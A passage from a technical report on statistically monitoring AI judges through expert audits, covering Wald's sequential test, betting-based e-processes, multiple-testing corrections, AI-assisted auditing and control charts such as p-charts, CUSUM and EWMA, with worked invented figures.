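The same calculation for a true rate of 8% gives 71 audits. A fixed-size test with the same error limits needs about 131, nearly twice as many. According to a theorem by Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz, no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer audits on average at either of the two true rates.

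The advantage shrinks when the true rate lies between the two rates. At 11.6%, the score has no tendency to rise or fall, and it takes about 103 audits on average to reach a boundary. The test then flags the level 44% of the time. Neither verdict counts as an error, so the lab should choose rates far enough apart to save audits but close enough that it can accept either verdict when the true rate lies between them. A single run can also go well past 131 audits.

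These averages assume that the score lands exactly on a boundary, but on audit 26 it overshot by 0.23. Overshoot makes the real averages several audits longer. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) explains that, because of overshoot, Wald's boundaries don't strictly guarantee the error limits. The false-alarm rate could be as high as $0.05/0.90 = 5.6\%$ and the miss rate as high as $0.10/0.95 = 10.5\%$, though the two can't add up to more than 15%. Boundaries of $\ln(1/0.05) = 3.00$ and $\ln 0.10 = -2.30$ guarantee both limits. The invented sequence would have crossed the higher boundary on the same audit.

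### E-processes as bets

Wald's test requires the lab to name an unacceptable disagreement rate, and the lab can draw a conclusion only when the test reaches a boundary. An e-process relaxes both restrictions. It can be thought of as a series of bets, made with imaginary money, against the claim that the disagreement rate is at most 8%.

The lab starts with a wealth of 1. Before each audit, it stakes a share $b_t$ of its current wealth on a disagreement. If the rate is exactly 8%, fair odds return $1/0.08 = 12.5$ times the stake when the expert disagrees and nothing otherwise. With $x_t = 1$ for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement, the wealth after audit $t$ is

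$$W_t = W_{t-1}\left(1 - b_t + \frac{b_t x_t}{0.08}\right).$$

The lab can choose each stake using all earlier results, as long as it chooses before seeing the next result. Here are five invented audits, with a larger stake after the first disagreement.

| Audit | Stake | Expert | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | Agrees | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 5% | Disagrees | $0.95 + 0.625 = 1.575$ | 1.50 |
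| 3 | 10% | Agrees | 0.90 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 10% | Disagrees | $0.90 + 1.25 = 2.15$ | 2.90 |
| 5 | 12% | Agrees | 0.88 | 2.55 |

If the claim is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large fortune is evidence against the claim. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ when the claim is true is at most $\alpha$. To keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, the lab raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

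Suppose the lab plans to stop betting as soon as its wealth reaches 20. Since wealth is never negative, its average final wealth is at least 20 times the chance of reaching 20. But the average can't exceed the starting wealth of 1, so that chance is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds however many times the lab checks its wealth along the way.

Wald's score is the logarithm of the wealth from betting a constant stake of 8.7%. This stake doubles the wealth after a disagreement and multiplies it by 0.913 after an agreement, and the logarithms of those factors are the 0.693 and −0.091 from before. The earlier sequence of 26 audits would produce a wealth of $2^7 \times 0.913^{19} \approx 22.7$, enough for an alarm.

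### What a lab gains from betting, and what it pays in speed

The guarantee holds for every rate up to 8%, whatever the true rate of a bad level, and for any stopping rule, including one the lab invents halfway through. Unlike with an ordinary test, the lab can stop because the money has run out, or continue past the planned end because the wealth has reached 12 and looks promising.

The guarantee also holds when results depend on each other, as long as the chance of a disagreement on the next audit is at most 8% whatever has happened so far. This is useful because, as *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues, the outputs of a deployed AI system form a dependent sequence, with prompts and users adapting to what came before. But the 8% condition fails if experts audit several items from one messy study in a row, so the rule of one item per level from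 each tree still applies.

The drawback is that the e-process is slower than Wald's test. With the 8.7% stake and a true rate of 16%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by 0.0345 per audit and has to reach $\ln 20 = 3.00$, which takes about 87 audits instead of the 69 for Wald's test. Part of the difference is that Wald's test stops without an alarm on one bad level in ten, while the e-process continues until it raises one.

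The right stake also depends on the true rate, which the lab doesn't know. The table shows roughly how many audits it takes to raise an alarm, ignoring overshoot.

| True rate | 8.7% stake, ideal for a rate of 16% | Ideal stake for the true rate | Wealth split among three stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 960 | 310 | 430 |
| 16% | 87 | 87 | 119 |
| 30% | 21 | 15 | 20 |

If the true rate is under 11.6%, the 8.7% stake loses money in the long run and may never produce an alarm, even if the rate is above 8%. The last column shows a hedge in which the lab puts a third of its starting wealth on each of three strategies, which are ideal for rates of 12%, 16% and 30%. The total is still a valid e-process. The strategy that suits the true rate has to multiply its share by 60 instead of 20. Compared with using the 8.7% stake alone, the hedge takes 32 more audits at a rate of 16% but saves more than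 500 at 12%.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues re-estimate the failure rate after every observation, then bet according to the latest estimate. In their experiments, this generally detected failures more often than betting on one fixed rate.

A lab can also recover some speed by avoiding overshoot. Suppose the wealth is 15. A disagreement would double it to 30, although 20 is enough for an alarm. Fischer and Ramdas cap the winnings at 20 and use what that saves to reduce the losses. The wealth after a disagreement is then multiplied by $20/15 = 1.333$, and the bet remains fair if an agreement multiplies it by

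$$\frac{1 - 0.08 \times 1.333}{0.92} = 0.971$$

instead of 0.913. So an agreement leaves the lab with 14.6 instead of 13.7. They prove that the improved test never stops later than the original.

This e-process can only flag a level. To clear one, the lab needs a second e-process that bets on agreements, against the claim that the rate is at least 16%. With a 10% error limit, the lab clears the level when the second e-process's wealth reaches 10. This takes at least 26 audits if the stake is set for an 8% rate.

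Both kinds of test have trouble when a level stays sound for a long time. Wald's test stops once it clears a level, and each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. An e-process can continue, but it loses wealth while the level is sound. After 200 audits at 8% with the 8.7% stake, the wealth will typically be about 0.0035. If the rate then jumps to 16%, an alarm takes about 250 more audits instead of 87. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues reduce this delay by dividing the starting wealth among bets that begin at different times, so that some of it remains when the failure starts. The next section covers CUSUM charts, which solve the problem differently.

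### One test per level

A lab with five levels could run a single test on all its audits together, but this can hide a bad level almost completely. If one level goes from 8% to 16% and the others stay at 8%, the pooled rate becomes

$$\frac{4 \times 8\% + 16\%}{5} = 9.6\%.$$

At that rate the 8.7% stake loses money, so an alarm is unlikely however many audits the lab collects. Even with the ideal stake, an alarm would take about 1,820 audits in total.

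If the lab tests each level separately, it needs the Bonferroni correction again. To keep the overall false-alarm chance at 5% across five levels, it raises the alarm threshold at each level from 20 to $5/0.05 = 100$. In general, the threshold for $K$ levels is $K/\alpha$, which limits the false-alarm chance at each level to at most $\alpha/K$. The overall chance is then at most $\alpha$, even if the results at different levels are related, as they will be when the audits come from the same trees.

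Using the higher threshold takes fewer audits than pooling. At a rate of 16%, the wealth takes $\ln 100/0.0345 \approx 134$ audits to reach 100, compared with 87 to reach 20. Across five levels, that is about 670 audits, roughly a third of what the pooled test needs with its ideal stake.

*Who Drifted* reports the same effect in a simulation with 30 combinations of topic and quality, such as the helpfulness of creative-writing answers. A mild decline affected one combination. A monitor that pooled the topics never detected it, whether it used expensive scores for 10%, 20% or 30% of the items. Separate monitors for each combination, with an alarm threshold of $30/0.1 = 300$, detected it in half the runs at 20% and in about 73% at 30%. At 10% they detected almost nothing, so separate monitors still need enough expensive scores.

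The error budget need not be split equally among the levels. If the lab has just replaced the model at level 1, it can assign 3 of the 5 percentage points to that level and half a point to each of the other four. The threshold becomes 33 for level 1 and 200 for the others. An alarm then takes about 102 audits at level 1, instead of 134, and about 154 at any other level.

When testing many levels or versions, a lab may prefer to limit the share of its alarms that are false. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, recommend the e-Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for this when testing many model updates. With five levels and a 5% limit, the procedure flags one level if its wealth is at least 100, two levels if both have at least 50, and three if all have at least 33.3. This makes several bad levels easier to flag at once, but allows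 a higher chance of at least one false alarm.

As with finished batches, the tests should count only errors that start at the level being tested. Otherwise, one fault near the bottom could set off the alarm at every level above it.

### Choosing what to audit next

An e-process allows more auditing when results look bad, because the decision to audit depends only on past results. *Who Drifted* tested a rule that raises the sampling rate as the wealth approaches the alarm threshold. A cheap judge scored every item, and a stronger, more expensive AI judge scored the sampled items. Starting from a 10% sampling rate, the rule detected the mild decline in 47% of runs, at 28% of the cost of scoring everything with the expensive judge. A fixed 20% rate detected it in 50% of runs and slightly sooner, at 33% of that cost. The saving is modest, but when nothing is wrong the rule requires few expensive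 scores beyond the minimum.

Two other rules chose items based on the cheap judge's scores and did worse. One used expensive scores for about three quarters of the items. The other never increased its sampling, because the cheap judge overrated the answers, so its scores showed no decline. An AI that picks audits for a level could miss a decline for the same reason if it resembles the level's judge.

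Choosing which *kind* of item to audit based on past results changes what an alarm means. Suppose a fifth of the judgments at a level concern messy studies and have a disagreement rate of 24%, while the rest have a rate of 4%. The overall rate is $0.2 \times 24\% + 0.8 \times 4\% = 8\%$, which the lab accepts. An expert who noticed the pattern and audited only messy studies would trigger an alarm after about 31 audits. The alarm would correctly indicate that some kind of item has a rate above 8%, but it would be a false alarm for the level as a whole.

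Zhou, Vossler and colleagues test the first of these statements, that an AI system meets a minimum accuracy on every group that makes up at least 5% of cases. An auditor can search for an exception in any way. In a simulation with science questions, an auditor who already knew the weak spot needed 15 to 25 observations to detect it. They also tested a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. An automatic auditor given no information about the categories learned to concentrate on the weak ones.

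Passing such an audit is weaker evidence than failing it. In the simulation, auditors who followed a plan fixed in advance often passed the faulty system. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues also prove that, until the auditor has made the planned number of attempts, no valid test can reliably establish that a search has come up empty.

### Saving expert labels with AI predictions

If the lab wants the average rate for the whole level, it can still favor some items, provided it draws them at random with known probabilities and corrects for those probabilities afterwards. It can also use an AI model to predict each expert verdict. Let $m$ be the predicted chance that an expert disagrees with a given judgment, and $\bar m$ the average prediction for all judgments at the level. Let $r$ be how often the lab draws the item compared with uniform sampling. After an audit with result $x$, the lab calculates

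$$z = \bar m + \frac{x - m}{r}$$

and bets on $z$ instead of $x$. The first term is what the AI predicts for the level, and the second uses the expert's verdict to correct it.

Suppose the average predicted chance of disagreement is 10%. The lab audits an item with a predicted chance of 5%, which it draws half as often as under uniform sampling. If the expert agrees, $z = 0.10 - 0.05/0.5 = 0$, and if the expert disagrees, $z = 0.10 + 0.95/0.5 = 2$. The average of $z$ over random draws equals the true disagreement rate even if the predictions are bad. Bad predictions make $z$ noisier and the test slower, but they don't add false alarms.

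*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate version to estimate an average human label. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare AI answers, its method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval 10 points wide that remains valid each time the results are checked. The best competing method needed about 1,100. The guarantee comes from selecting audits at random, so it allows the AI judges to be biased or share each other's mistakes, and it held in simulations where all the judges failed on the same 8% of items. It doesn't cover mistakes in the human labels, so the corrections for auditor error are still necessary.

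Their simulations also compared ways of choosing which items to audit. Auditing where the AI judges were uncertain worked about as well as choosing uniformly, and auditing where they disagreed was clearly worse. A rule that used past audits to learn where human labels were hard to predict needed about 10% fewer labels. A lab without much past data could therefore start with uniform sampling and lose little.

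Zhou, Xie and Liu show that rarely auditing the items that the AI is sure about can backfire in a betting test. Suppose the AI is 99% sure that an expert will dispute a judgment, and the lab draws such items a tenth as often as under uniform sampling. If the expert agrees with the judgment, $z = 0.10 - 0.99/0.1 = -9.8$. The lab must make every bet small enough to survive that result, even if it never happens. Here the largest safe bet is less than a tenth of the bet that suits a true rate of 16%. They propose drawing each item at least in proportion to the damage that a surprising verdict could do.

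They compared methods for deciding whether a model update had improved accuracy, reduced it or left it about the same. On a large set of multiple-choice questions, with Claude Opus 5.5 making the predictions, uniform sampling without predictions needed 5.4 times as many labels as their method. Uniform sampling with predictions needed 1.36 times as many, so most of the saving came from the predictions rather than the choice of items. The standard design for minimizing variance, which seldom labels items the AI is sure about, needed 9.5 times as many. In simulations, that design needed more labels as the AI's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Predicting expert disagreements about a research conclusion is probably much harder than answering multiple-choice questions, so a lab should expect smaller savings.

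A lab could also count an AI check as weak evidence, even without an expert audit. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends Wald's test in this way. Suppose an AI checker flags 60% of the judgments that an expert would dispute and 10% of the others. It then flags 14% of all judgments if the disagreement rate is 8%, and 18% if the rate is 16%. A flagged judgment adds $\ln(0.18/0.14) = 0.251$ to Wald's score, and an unflagged one adds $\ln(0.82/0.86) = -0.048$. If an expert then confirms the flag, the score rises by another 0.442, for a total of 0.693, the usual amount for a disagreement.

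At a true rate of 16%, one expert audit provides as much evidence as about 5.6 of these AI checks, so using the checker alone would be cheaper than using experts alone if a check cost less than about 18% of an audit. With Ham and colleagues' method, the lab chooses at each step whether to use the AI, an expert, or the AI and then an expert. The lab buys a fixed pool of items in advance, so the method includes a fallback test in case the pool runs out before the score reaches a boundary. In their numerical examples, the method cost up to 39% less than the cheaper of using only experts or only the AI. The savings were largest when expert review was moderately priced, since one source is clearly better when review is very cheap or very expensive.

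This method depends on knowing the checker's error rates, unlike the methods that correct predictions with randomly chosen expert labels. If the checker began to flag 15% of undisputed judgments instead of 10%, it would flag 18.6% of all judgments at a level with a disagreement rate of 8%. That is more than the 18% expected from an unacceptable level, so the lab would probably judge this sound level unacceptable. Ham and colleagues estimate the error rates from a pilot in which experts and the AI judge the same items, and they allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. The estimates may no longer hold if the checker later changes, so the lab would have to repeat the pilot after every update.

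## Control charts for watching every level over months

A lab that relies on its judges for years has to keep checking them after a test ends. It can use a control chart, which plots a statistic from each new audit or batch of audits and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses a limit. Otherwise, monitoring continues. Walter Shewhart introduced control charts in the 1920s to monitor factory production, and hospitals now use them to monitor surgery.

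Most charts will eventually raise a false alarm, so there is little point in capping the chance of one at 5%. Statisticians instead describe a chart by its average run length, the average number of audits before an alarm. This should be long while a level is sound and short once the level has got worse, but adjusting the limit to improve one usually worsens the other. There is no customary average run length comparable to the 5% convention. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, tracked deaths within 30 days of heart surgery and chose limits that would give a false signal about once every nine years.

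A lab uses a control chart in two phases. In the baseline phase, it audits each level during a period it accepts as sound and estimates that level's usual disagreement rate. In the monitoring phase, it fixes the control limits and compares new audits with them.

### Counting disagreements in batches

Shewhart's chart for proportions is the p-chart. Its upper limit is usually the baseline plus three standard errors. For a baseline of 8% and batches of 50 audits, that is

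$$0.08 + 3\sqrt{\frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{50}} = 0.195.$$

Nine disagreements in a batch are 18%, which is inside the limit, and ten are 20%, so ten or more raise the alarm.

If the level's disagreement rate is still 8%, the binomial distribution gives a 0.56% chance of ten or more disagreements, and so of a false alarm. That is about four times the 0.135% that a normal curve puts above three standard errors. SAS's *PCHART Statement* uses three standard errors by default but can set limits from a chosen probability, which is safer for small batches.

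At 0.56% per batch, false alarms come 177 batches apart on average, which is about 8,900 audits, or 15 years at one batch a month. But the wait varies widely. The chance of at least one false alarm is 6.6% in the first year and about 50% by batch 123.

If the disagreement rate doubles to 16%, each batch has a 27% chance of raising the alarm. The chart then takes an average of 3.7 batches, or 184 audits, to detect the change, and has a 39% chance of missing it in all of the first three batches.

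### How a poor baseline spoils the chart

Those figures assume the lab knows the baseline is 8%. If it instead estimates the baseline from 100 audits, the sample could easily contain 5 or 11 disagreements even though the true rate is 8%.

| Estimated baseline | Disagreements that raise an alarm | Average batches between false alarms | Chance of catching a rate of 16% in one batch |
|---|---|---|---|
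| 5% | 8 of 50 | 23 | 56% |
| 8% | 10 of 50 | 177 | 27% |
| 11% | 13 of 50 | 8,700 | 5% |

About 36% of samples this size would give an estimate at least as far off as the one in the first or last row. Even 1,000 baseline audits leave a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. An estimate of 7% moves the alarm to nine disagreements, with a false alarm every 60 batches on average, while an estimate of 9% moves it to eleven, with a false alarm about every 590 batches.

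A chart that performs well on average over all possible baseline samples can still perform badly for a lab that happened to draw a bad one. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) separates average performance from performance given a particular baseline. For the latter, it suggests requiring that only a small share of possible baseline samples produce a chart with too short a run between false alarms. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) shows how to meet such a requirement by resampling the baseline data many times to see how far the estimate could be from the truth, then raising the limit until the chart is good enough in, say, 90% of cases.

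For yes-or-no audits, a rough version needs no resampling. A lab with 80 disagreements in 1,000 baseline audits can be about 90% confident that the true rate is at most 9.1%. At that rate, an alarm set at ten disagreements would give a false alarm once in 74 batches on average, and one set at eleven would give one once in 215. So the lab should use eleven if it wants an average of at least 177 batches between false alarms. If the true rate is 16%, each batch then has a 17% chance of setting off the alarm instead of 27%, which is a good reason to collect a larger baseline.

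A control chart detects only changes from the baseline, so more audits can't fix a baseline taken from a bad period. If a level already had a 16% disagreement rate during the baseline phase, the limit becomes 31.6%, the alarm needs 16 disagreements in 50, and the chart will go decades without flagging the level. Before accepting a baseline, the lab should check that the rate is tolerable, for example with the certificates for sound levels described earlier.

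False alarms also occur in the baseline phase, and *Phase I Control Charts for Independent Bernoulli Data* finds that they become more likely as the number of baseline batches grows. With 20 batches and the earlier 0.56% rate, the chance that at least one crosses the limit is 11%. Throwing out every such batch would bias the baseline downward, so a lab should remove one only after finding out what went wrong.

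The baseline should stay fixed as audits arrive. Steiner and colleagues warn that a chart whose baseline follows the data can miss a slow decline, because the standard declines too. They keep theirs fixed and run a second chart that looks for improvement. If the second chart signals, the lab should estimate a new baseline, because a level that has improved from 8% to 4% could slip back to 8% without raising an alarm on the old chart. A planned change, such as a new model at one level, also calls for a new baseline. Xie similarly notes that guarantees for deployed AI systems may need rebuilding after a detected change.

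### Adding up evidence with a CUSUM

A p-chart judges each batch alone, so three batches with nine disagreements each raise no alarm. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, carries evidence forward. The version for single yes-or-no results is the Bernoulli CUSUM. It uses the same scores $w_t$ as Wald's test, here again 0.693 for a disagreement and −0.091 for an agreement, but its total can't fall below zero:

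$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + w_t).$$

Here is an invented run of 17 audits.

| Audit | Expert | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agrees | 0 |
| 2 | Disagrees | 0.69 |
| 3 to 9 | Agrees each time | Falls to 0.06 |
| 10 and 11 | Agrees both times | 0 |
| 12 | Disagrees | 0.69 |
| 13 | Agrees | 0.60 |
| 14 | Disagrees | 1.30 |
| 15 and 16 | Agrees both times | 1.11 |
| 17 | Disagrees | 1.81 |

At audit 10 the score would have been −0.03, so the chart sets it to zero. This reset solves the problem that e-processes had with long sound periods, because a good year can't push the score below zero and offset evidence of a later failure.

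Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, show that credit from earlier survivals can hide a run of deaths on a chart without a floor. They simulated patients with a 10% death rate and inserted six deaths in a row just before the hundredth patient. At patient 100, all the CUSUM charts were over their limit, but only 32% of the charts that added up expected minus observed deaths were.

To set the alarm threshold, the lab can simulate audits:

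1. Generate a long stream of audits with a disagreement rate of 8%.
2. Run the CUSUM until it crosses a trial threshold, and write down how many audits that took.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and average the results.
4. Raise the threshold if the average is too short, or lower it if the average is longer than necessary.

Steiner and colleagues used a faster method. They rounded the score to about 250 possible values and calculated the average directly from the probabilities of moving between them.

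By a standard approximation, a threshold of about 5.3 gives roughly the same false-alarm rate as the p-chart. Eight disagreements in a row would be enough to cross it.

| | P-chart, batches of 50 | CUSUM, threshold of 5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average audits between false alarms | 8,900 | About 9,200 |
| Average audits to detect a rate of 16% from the start | 184 | About 133 |
| The same, if the change comes later | About 190 | About 120 |

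The last row is the more realistic comparison. A change will usually fall in the middle of a p-chart's batch, where earlier good audits dilute it. The CUSUM will usually be somewhat above zero when the change happens, and so closer to its threshold.

Both charts assume that audits are independent. In *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, Mousavi and Reynolds calculated that, with a baseline of 1%, a correlation of 0.1 between consecutive results cut the average run between false alarms from about 29,000 observations to 11,200 for the p-chart and 12,700 for a CUSUM. Even with one audit per level from each tree, some correlation may remain if the experts work through a week of similar studies in order, so it is worth shuffling the queue.

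### Weighted averages, and charts that people can read

An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, gives recent batches the most weight. After each batch, the lab might add 80% of the old average to 20% of the new disagreement rate. Suppose the average starts at 8% and four batches of 50 have 6, 8, 7 and 8 disagreements. The average rises to 8.8%, 10.2%, 11.0% and 12.0%. The long-run standard error of the average is one third of a single batch's, or 1.28 points, so the limit is $8 + 3 \times 1.28 = 11.8\%$. The fourth batch raises an alarm, although none of the four exceeds the p-chart's limit.

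*Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* (Inadomi, Singh and colleagues, 2020) compared these charts as ways to catch practices that ordered bone scans against guidelines set by their group of 44 urology practices in Michigan. The simulation had 26 patients per quarter, and the share of unneeded scans rose from 5.9% to 11.4%. Each chart had the same 10% chance of a false signal over five years. On average, the p-chart took 23 quarters to detect the rise, the Bernoulli CUSUM took 6.7 and the EWMA took 5.5.

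The p-chart's result of nearly six years is a reason to be wary of small batches. The gap between CUSUM and EWMA is less informative, since Inadomi and colleagues note that past studies found only modest differences. *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* reports that a comparison by Neuburger and colleagues favored the CUSUM for detecting sudden rises in harm to patients. The EWMA is easier to read because its value estimates the current rate, whereas a CUSUM score of 3.1 means little to most people. A lab can get both advantages by plotting the EWMA and running a CUSUM in the background to trigger alarms. Steiner and Woodall recommend the same arrangement for surgeons who prefer a simpler plot.

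### Few audits at the top

A lab may get just ten audits a month at the top level, which is very few for detecting a change. With a baseline disagreement rate of 8%, a p-chart signals an alarm only when a month has at least four disagreements. If the rate doubled to 16%, the chance of an alarm in a given month would be only 6%.

Charts that update after every audit don't require waiting for a batch to fill. The simplest is the g-chart, which plots the number of cases between failures. *The problem with dichotomizing quality improvement measures* gives an example from anesthesia records in which a g-chart showed trends that weren't visible in a p-chart of the same data. A CUSUM of these gaps is equivalent to a Bernoulli CUSUM that starts above zero, so a lab that already runs a Bernoulli CUSUM doesn't need another chart.

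Even so, 133 audits take more than a year at ten a month. The lab can shorten the delay by setting its acceptable false-alarm rate per month rather than per audit. Lowering the threshold from 5.3 to 3.7 cuts the delay to about 87 audits. False alarms become more frequent, at one in about 1,700 audits, but at this pace that is still one in 14 years. Larger failures also show up sooner. With the original threshold, a rate of 24% takes about 53 audits to detect.

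### Allowing for difficult items

A run of difficult items can look like a failing judge. In the earlier invented level, experts disputed 24% of judgments on messy studies and 4% of the rest. If messy studies grow from a fifth of the work to two fifths, the overall rate rises from 8% to

$$0.4 \times 24\% + 0.6 \times 4\% = 12\%,$$

although the judge is as good as before on both kinds. The p-chart would then raise an alarm about once in 14 batches instead of once in 177.

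Steiner and colleagues deal with this by giving each case a score that depends on its expected risk. If $p$ is the expected chance of disagreement for an item and the chart looks for a doubling of the odds, then

$$w = \ln\frac{2}{1+p} \text{ after a disagreement,} \qquad w = \ln\frac{1}{1+p} \text{ after an agreement.}$$

A disagreement adds 0.654 on an ordinary study, with $p = 4\%$, but only 0.478 on a messy study, because disagreements are more likely there. An agreement subtracts 0.039 on an ordinary study and 0.215 on a messy one.

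They tried this on 6,994 heart operations at one British center between 1992 and 1998, using the first two years as the baseline. The estimated risk of death ranged from 2.5% for the easiest patients to 86% for the hardest. A plain CUSUM signaled that the trainee surgeons were unusually good and that one experienced surgeon was unusually bad. Both signals disappeared after risk adjustment, because the trainees had been operating on easier patients than the experienced surgeon. In their calculations, the scores above needed 215 patients to detect a doubling of the odds of death, compared with 485 for a running total of observed minus expected deaths, at the same false-alarm rate.

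Risk adjustment is only as reliable as the risk ratings it uses. The scale that Steiner and colleagues used leaves out some real risk factors, such as how hard the coronary arteries are to operate on, because surgeons could exaggerate them and then always appear to do better than expected. For the same reason, neither a level's judge nor the team responsible for it should rate that level's difficulty.

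### Judging a level by what it received

Inherited errors can set off charts at levels that have nothing wrong with them. Suppose the error rate at level 0 rises from 5% to 15% in the earlier invented stack with no bad level, and nothing else changes. The table assumes that the experts make no mistakes and that each level has a p-chart with 200 audits a month.

| Level | Error rate before | Error rate after | Errors that raise an alarm | Chance of an alarm in the first month |
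|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 15.0% | 20 of 200 | 98% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 16.9% | 29 of 200 | 84% |
| 2 | 11.1% | 18.5% | 36 of 200 | 61% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 19.9% | 42 of 200 | 38% |
| 4 | 15.7% | 21.1% | 47 of 200 | 23% |

Within a few months, the lab will probably have five alarms and one fault.

Factories have the same problem when one production step feeds the next. In 1984 G. X. Zhang introduced cause-selecting charts, which track a step's quality after adjusting for the quality of its input. Yang and Yeh (2011), in *Using cause selecting control charts to monitor dependent process stages*, adapted them to counts of defects. They fit a line that predicts the second step's defects from the first step's, and chart how far each sample is from the line. Other versions, for yes-or-no outcomes, use a logistic curve instead, which keeps the prediction between 0 and 100%.

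Yang and Yeh's example has 24 samples of 100 ceiling-fan covers with two kinds of paint defect. Ordinary charts flagged only sample 20, for the first kind. The cause-selecting pair also flagged sample 10, which had 14 defects of the second kind but only 3 of the first. The example isn't entirely convincing, because sample 11 had 15 of the second kind and 2 of the first, which puts it further from the line, yet the paper lists it as normal. Yang and Yeh also conclude from simulations that their charts are always faster than ordinary ones, but the ordinary charts were faster in several of their own results. The better reason to use cause-selecting charts is that they indicate which step to look at.

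Audits make the adjustment easier than it is in a factory. If experts record the answer that a judge's inputs supported, the lab can chart each level's own errors directly. In the example, the rate of these errors stays at 4% for levels 1 to 4, so only level 0's chart should raise an alarm.

A lab without those answers can still predict each level's error rate from the one below, using the formula for how errors build up. If level 0 is wrong 15% of the time, level 1 should be wrong 16.9% of the time, so 34 errors in 200 audits (17%) at level 1 would be no cause for alarm. But the lab has also measured level 0's error rate with only 200 audits, so the prediction is uncertain. Allowing for this uncertainty makes the limits at level 1 about 30% wider, even if the lab knows the own-error and carry-over rates exactly.

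### The false-alarm rate of five charts together

Five charts raise more false alarms than one, even when each counts only its own level's errors. Suppose every level has a baseline of 8% and gets 50 audits a month. If the results at different levels are independent, the chance that at least one p-chart raises a false alarm in a given month is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0056)^5 = 2.8\%.$$

The lab can expect a false alarm about every three years instead of every 15, and the chance of at least one in a year rises from 6.6% to 29%. If the audits come from the same trees, false alarms will tend to coincide, and the chance of at least one in a year will be somewhat lower than 29%.

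Requiring eleven disagreements instead of ten on each p-chart brings the five charts together back to one false alarm in about ten years, but the average delay at a rate of 16% grows from 184 audits to 301. Adding $\ln 5 = 1.6$ to the CUSUM's threshold makes false alarms about five times rarer at each level, and the delay grows only from 133 audits to about 180. Five corrected CUSUMs are therefore still slightly faster than five uncorrected p-charts.

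### E-detectors

A CUSUM's threshold is only as good as the simulation behind it, which assumes independent audits. An e-detector needs no simulation and puts up with more kinds of dependence. It starts a new bet of one unit before every audit, using the rules for e-processes, and adds up the wealth of all the bets so far. There is always a fresh bet, so a long sound period doesn't use up the money. With the earlier stake, the total $M$ follows

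$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1}) \times \begin{cases} 2 & \text{after a disagreement} \\ 0.913 & \text{after an agreement.} \end{cases}$$

If the lab raises the alarm when $M$ reaches 8,900, the average run before a false alarm is at least 8,900 audits, as long as the chance of a disagreement, given the results so far, never exceeds 8%. The trade-off is slower detection. When the disagreement rate is 16%, the alarm takes roughly 155 audits, compared with 133 for the CUSUM.

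*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) extends e-detectors to text and images, where nobody knows in advance what might change. The detector learns what to bet on as data arrive, and compares each new item with a fixed set from the sound period. In one version, a language model proposes the concepts to watch. On three real datasets, including one from a hospital's AI note-taker, these adaptive detectors found changes sooner than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level. A lab could use one on the text that passes between levels, and might learn, before any expert audited the results, that level-0 verdicts had become longer and more hedged.

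Their guarantee is weaker than the one for a known 8% limit. It requires independent observations and becomes exact only as the comparison set grows. In their experiments, 30 comparison items were enough to control the average run length. But that average is taken over many possible comparison sets, so a lab with one unrepresentative set could do much worse, as with the p-chart's baseline.

### From surgeons to AI judges

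Abou Mrad and colleagues proposed in November 2026 that hospitals use risk-adjusted CUSUMs or sequential tests like Wald's to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge on randomly audited cases. Their example is an AI note-taker that starts to omit follow-up instructions. A judge whose criteria don't cover follow-up would keep giving the notes good scores, and only the clinicians' audits would show the omissions. The researchers also want hospitals to report the size and frequency of the audits, the alarm thresholds, and which changes the monitoring could detect and how quickly.

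This is still a proposal. Abou Mrad and colleagues report no hospital that has tried it, and they say the feasibility and benefits of their requirements need testing. The proposal also covers a single judge rather than a stack. Control charts have been used for longer to track surgical deaths, which are much easier to count than wrong judgments. The Michigan urology group is a closer precedent because it checks doctors' decisions against a written standard, and in 2020 it was introducing EWMA charts to do so. But a guideline on bone scans gives a clear answer for nearly every patient, while experts auditing the top level of a tree often disagree.

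Abou Mrad and colleagues would respond to an alarm by reviewing the AI system, the judge, its grading criteria and the mix of cases. They advise against simply switching off a judge that blocks unsafe outputs, because that could remove a safeguard before anyone has checked the fallback.

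## Working out what caused an alarm

Suppose the control chart for level 3 raises an alarm. (All the figures for this lab are invented.) The baseline was 80 disagreements in 1,000 audits, or 8%. A chart is most likely to raise an alarm when chance adds to a real rise, so the audits that trigger it tend to exaggerate the change. The lab therefore orders 200 fresh audits. The experts disagree with the assisted judgment on 34 of them, or 17%, compared with the roughly 16 disagreements expected at the baseline rate.

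So the rise is real, and the cause could be worse judgment at level 3, worse inputs, changed auditors or harder items. Inherited errors could still be a cause because this chart counts every disagreement with the expert's true answer. If the experts had also recorded which answer the inputs supported, the lab could largely determine from its existing records whether inherited errors caused the rise.

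### Checking the records first

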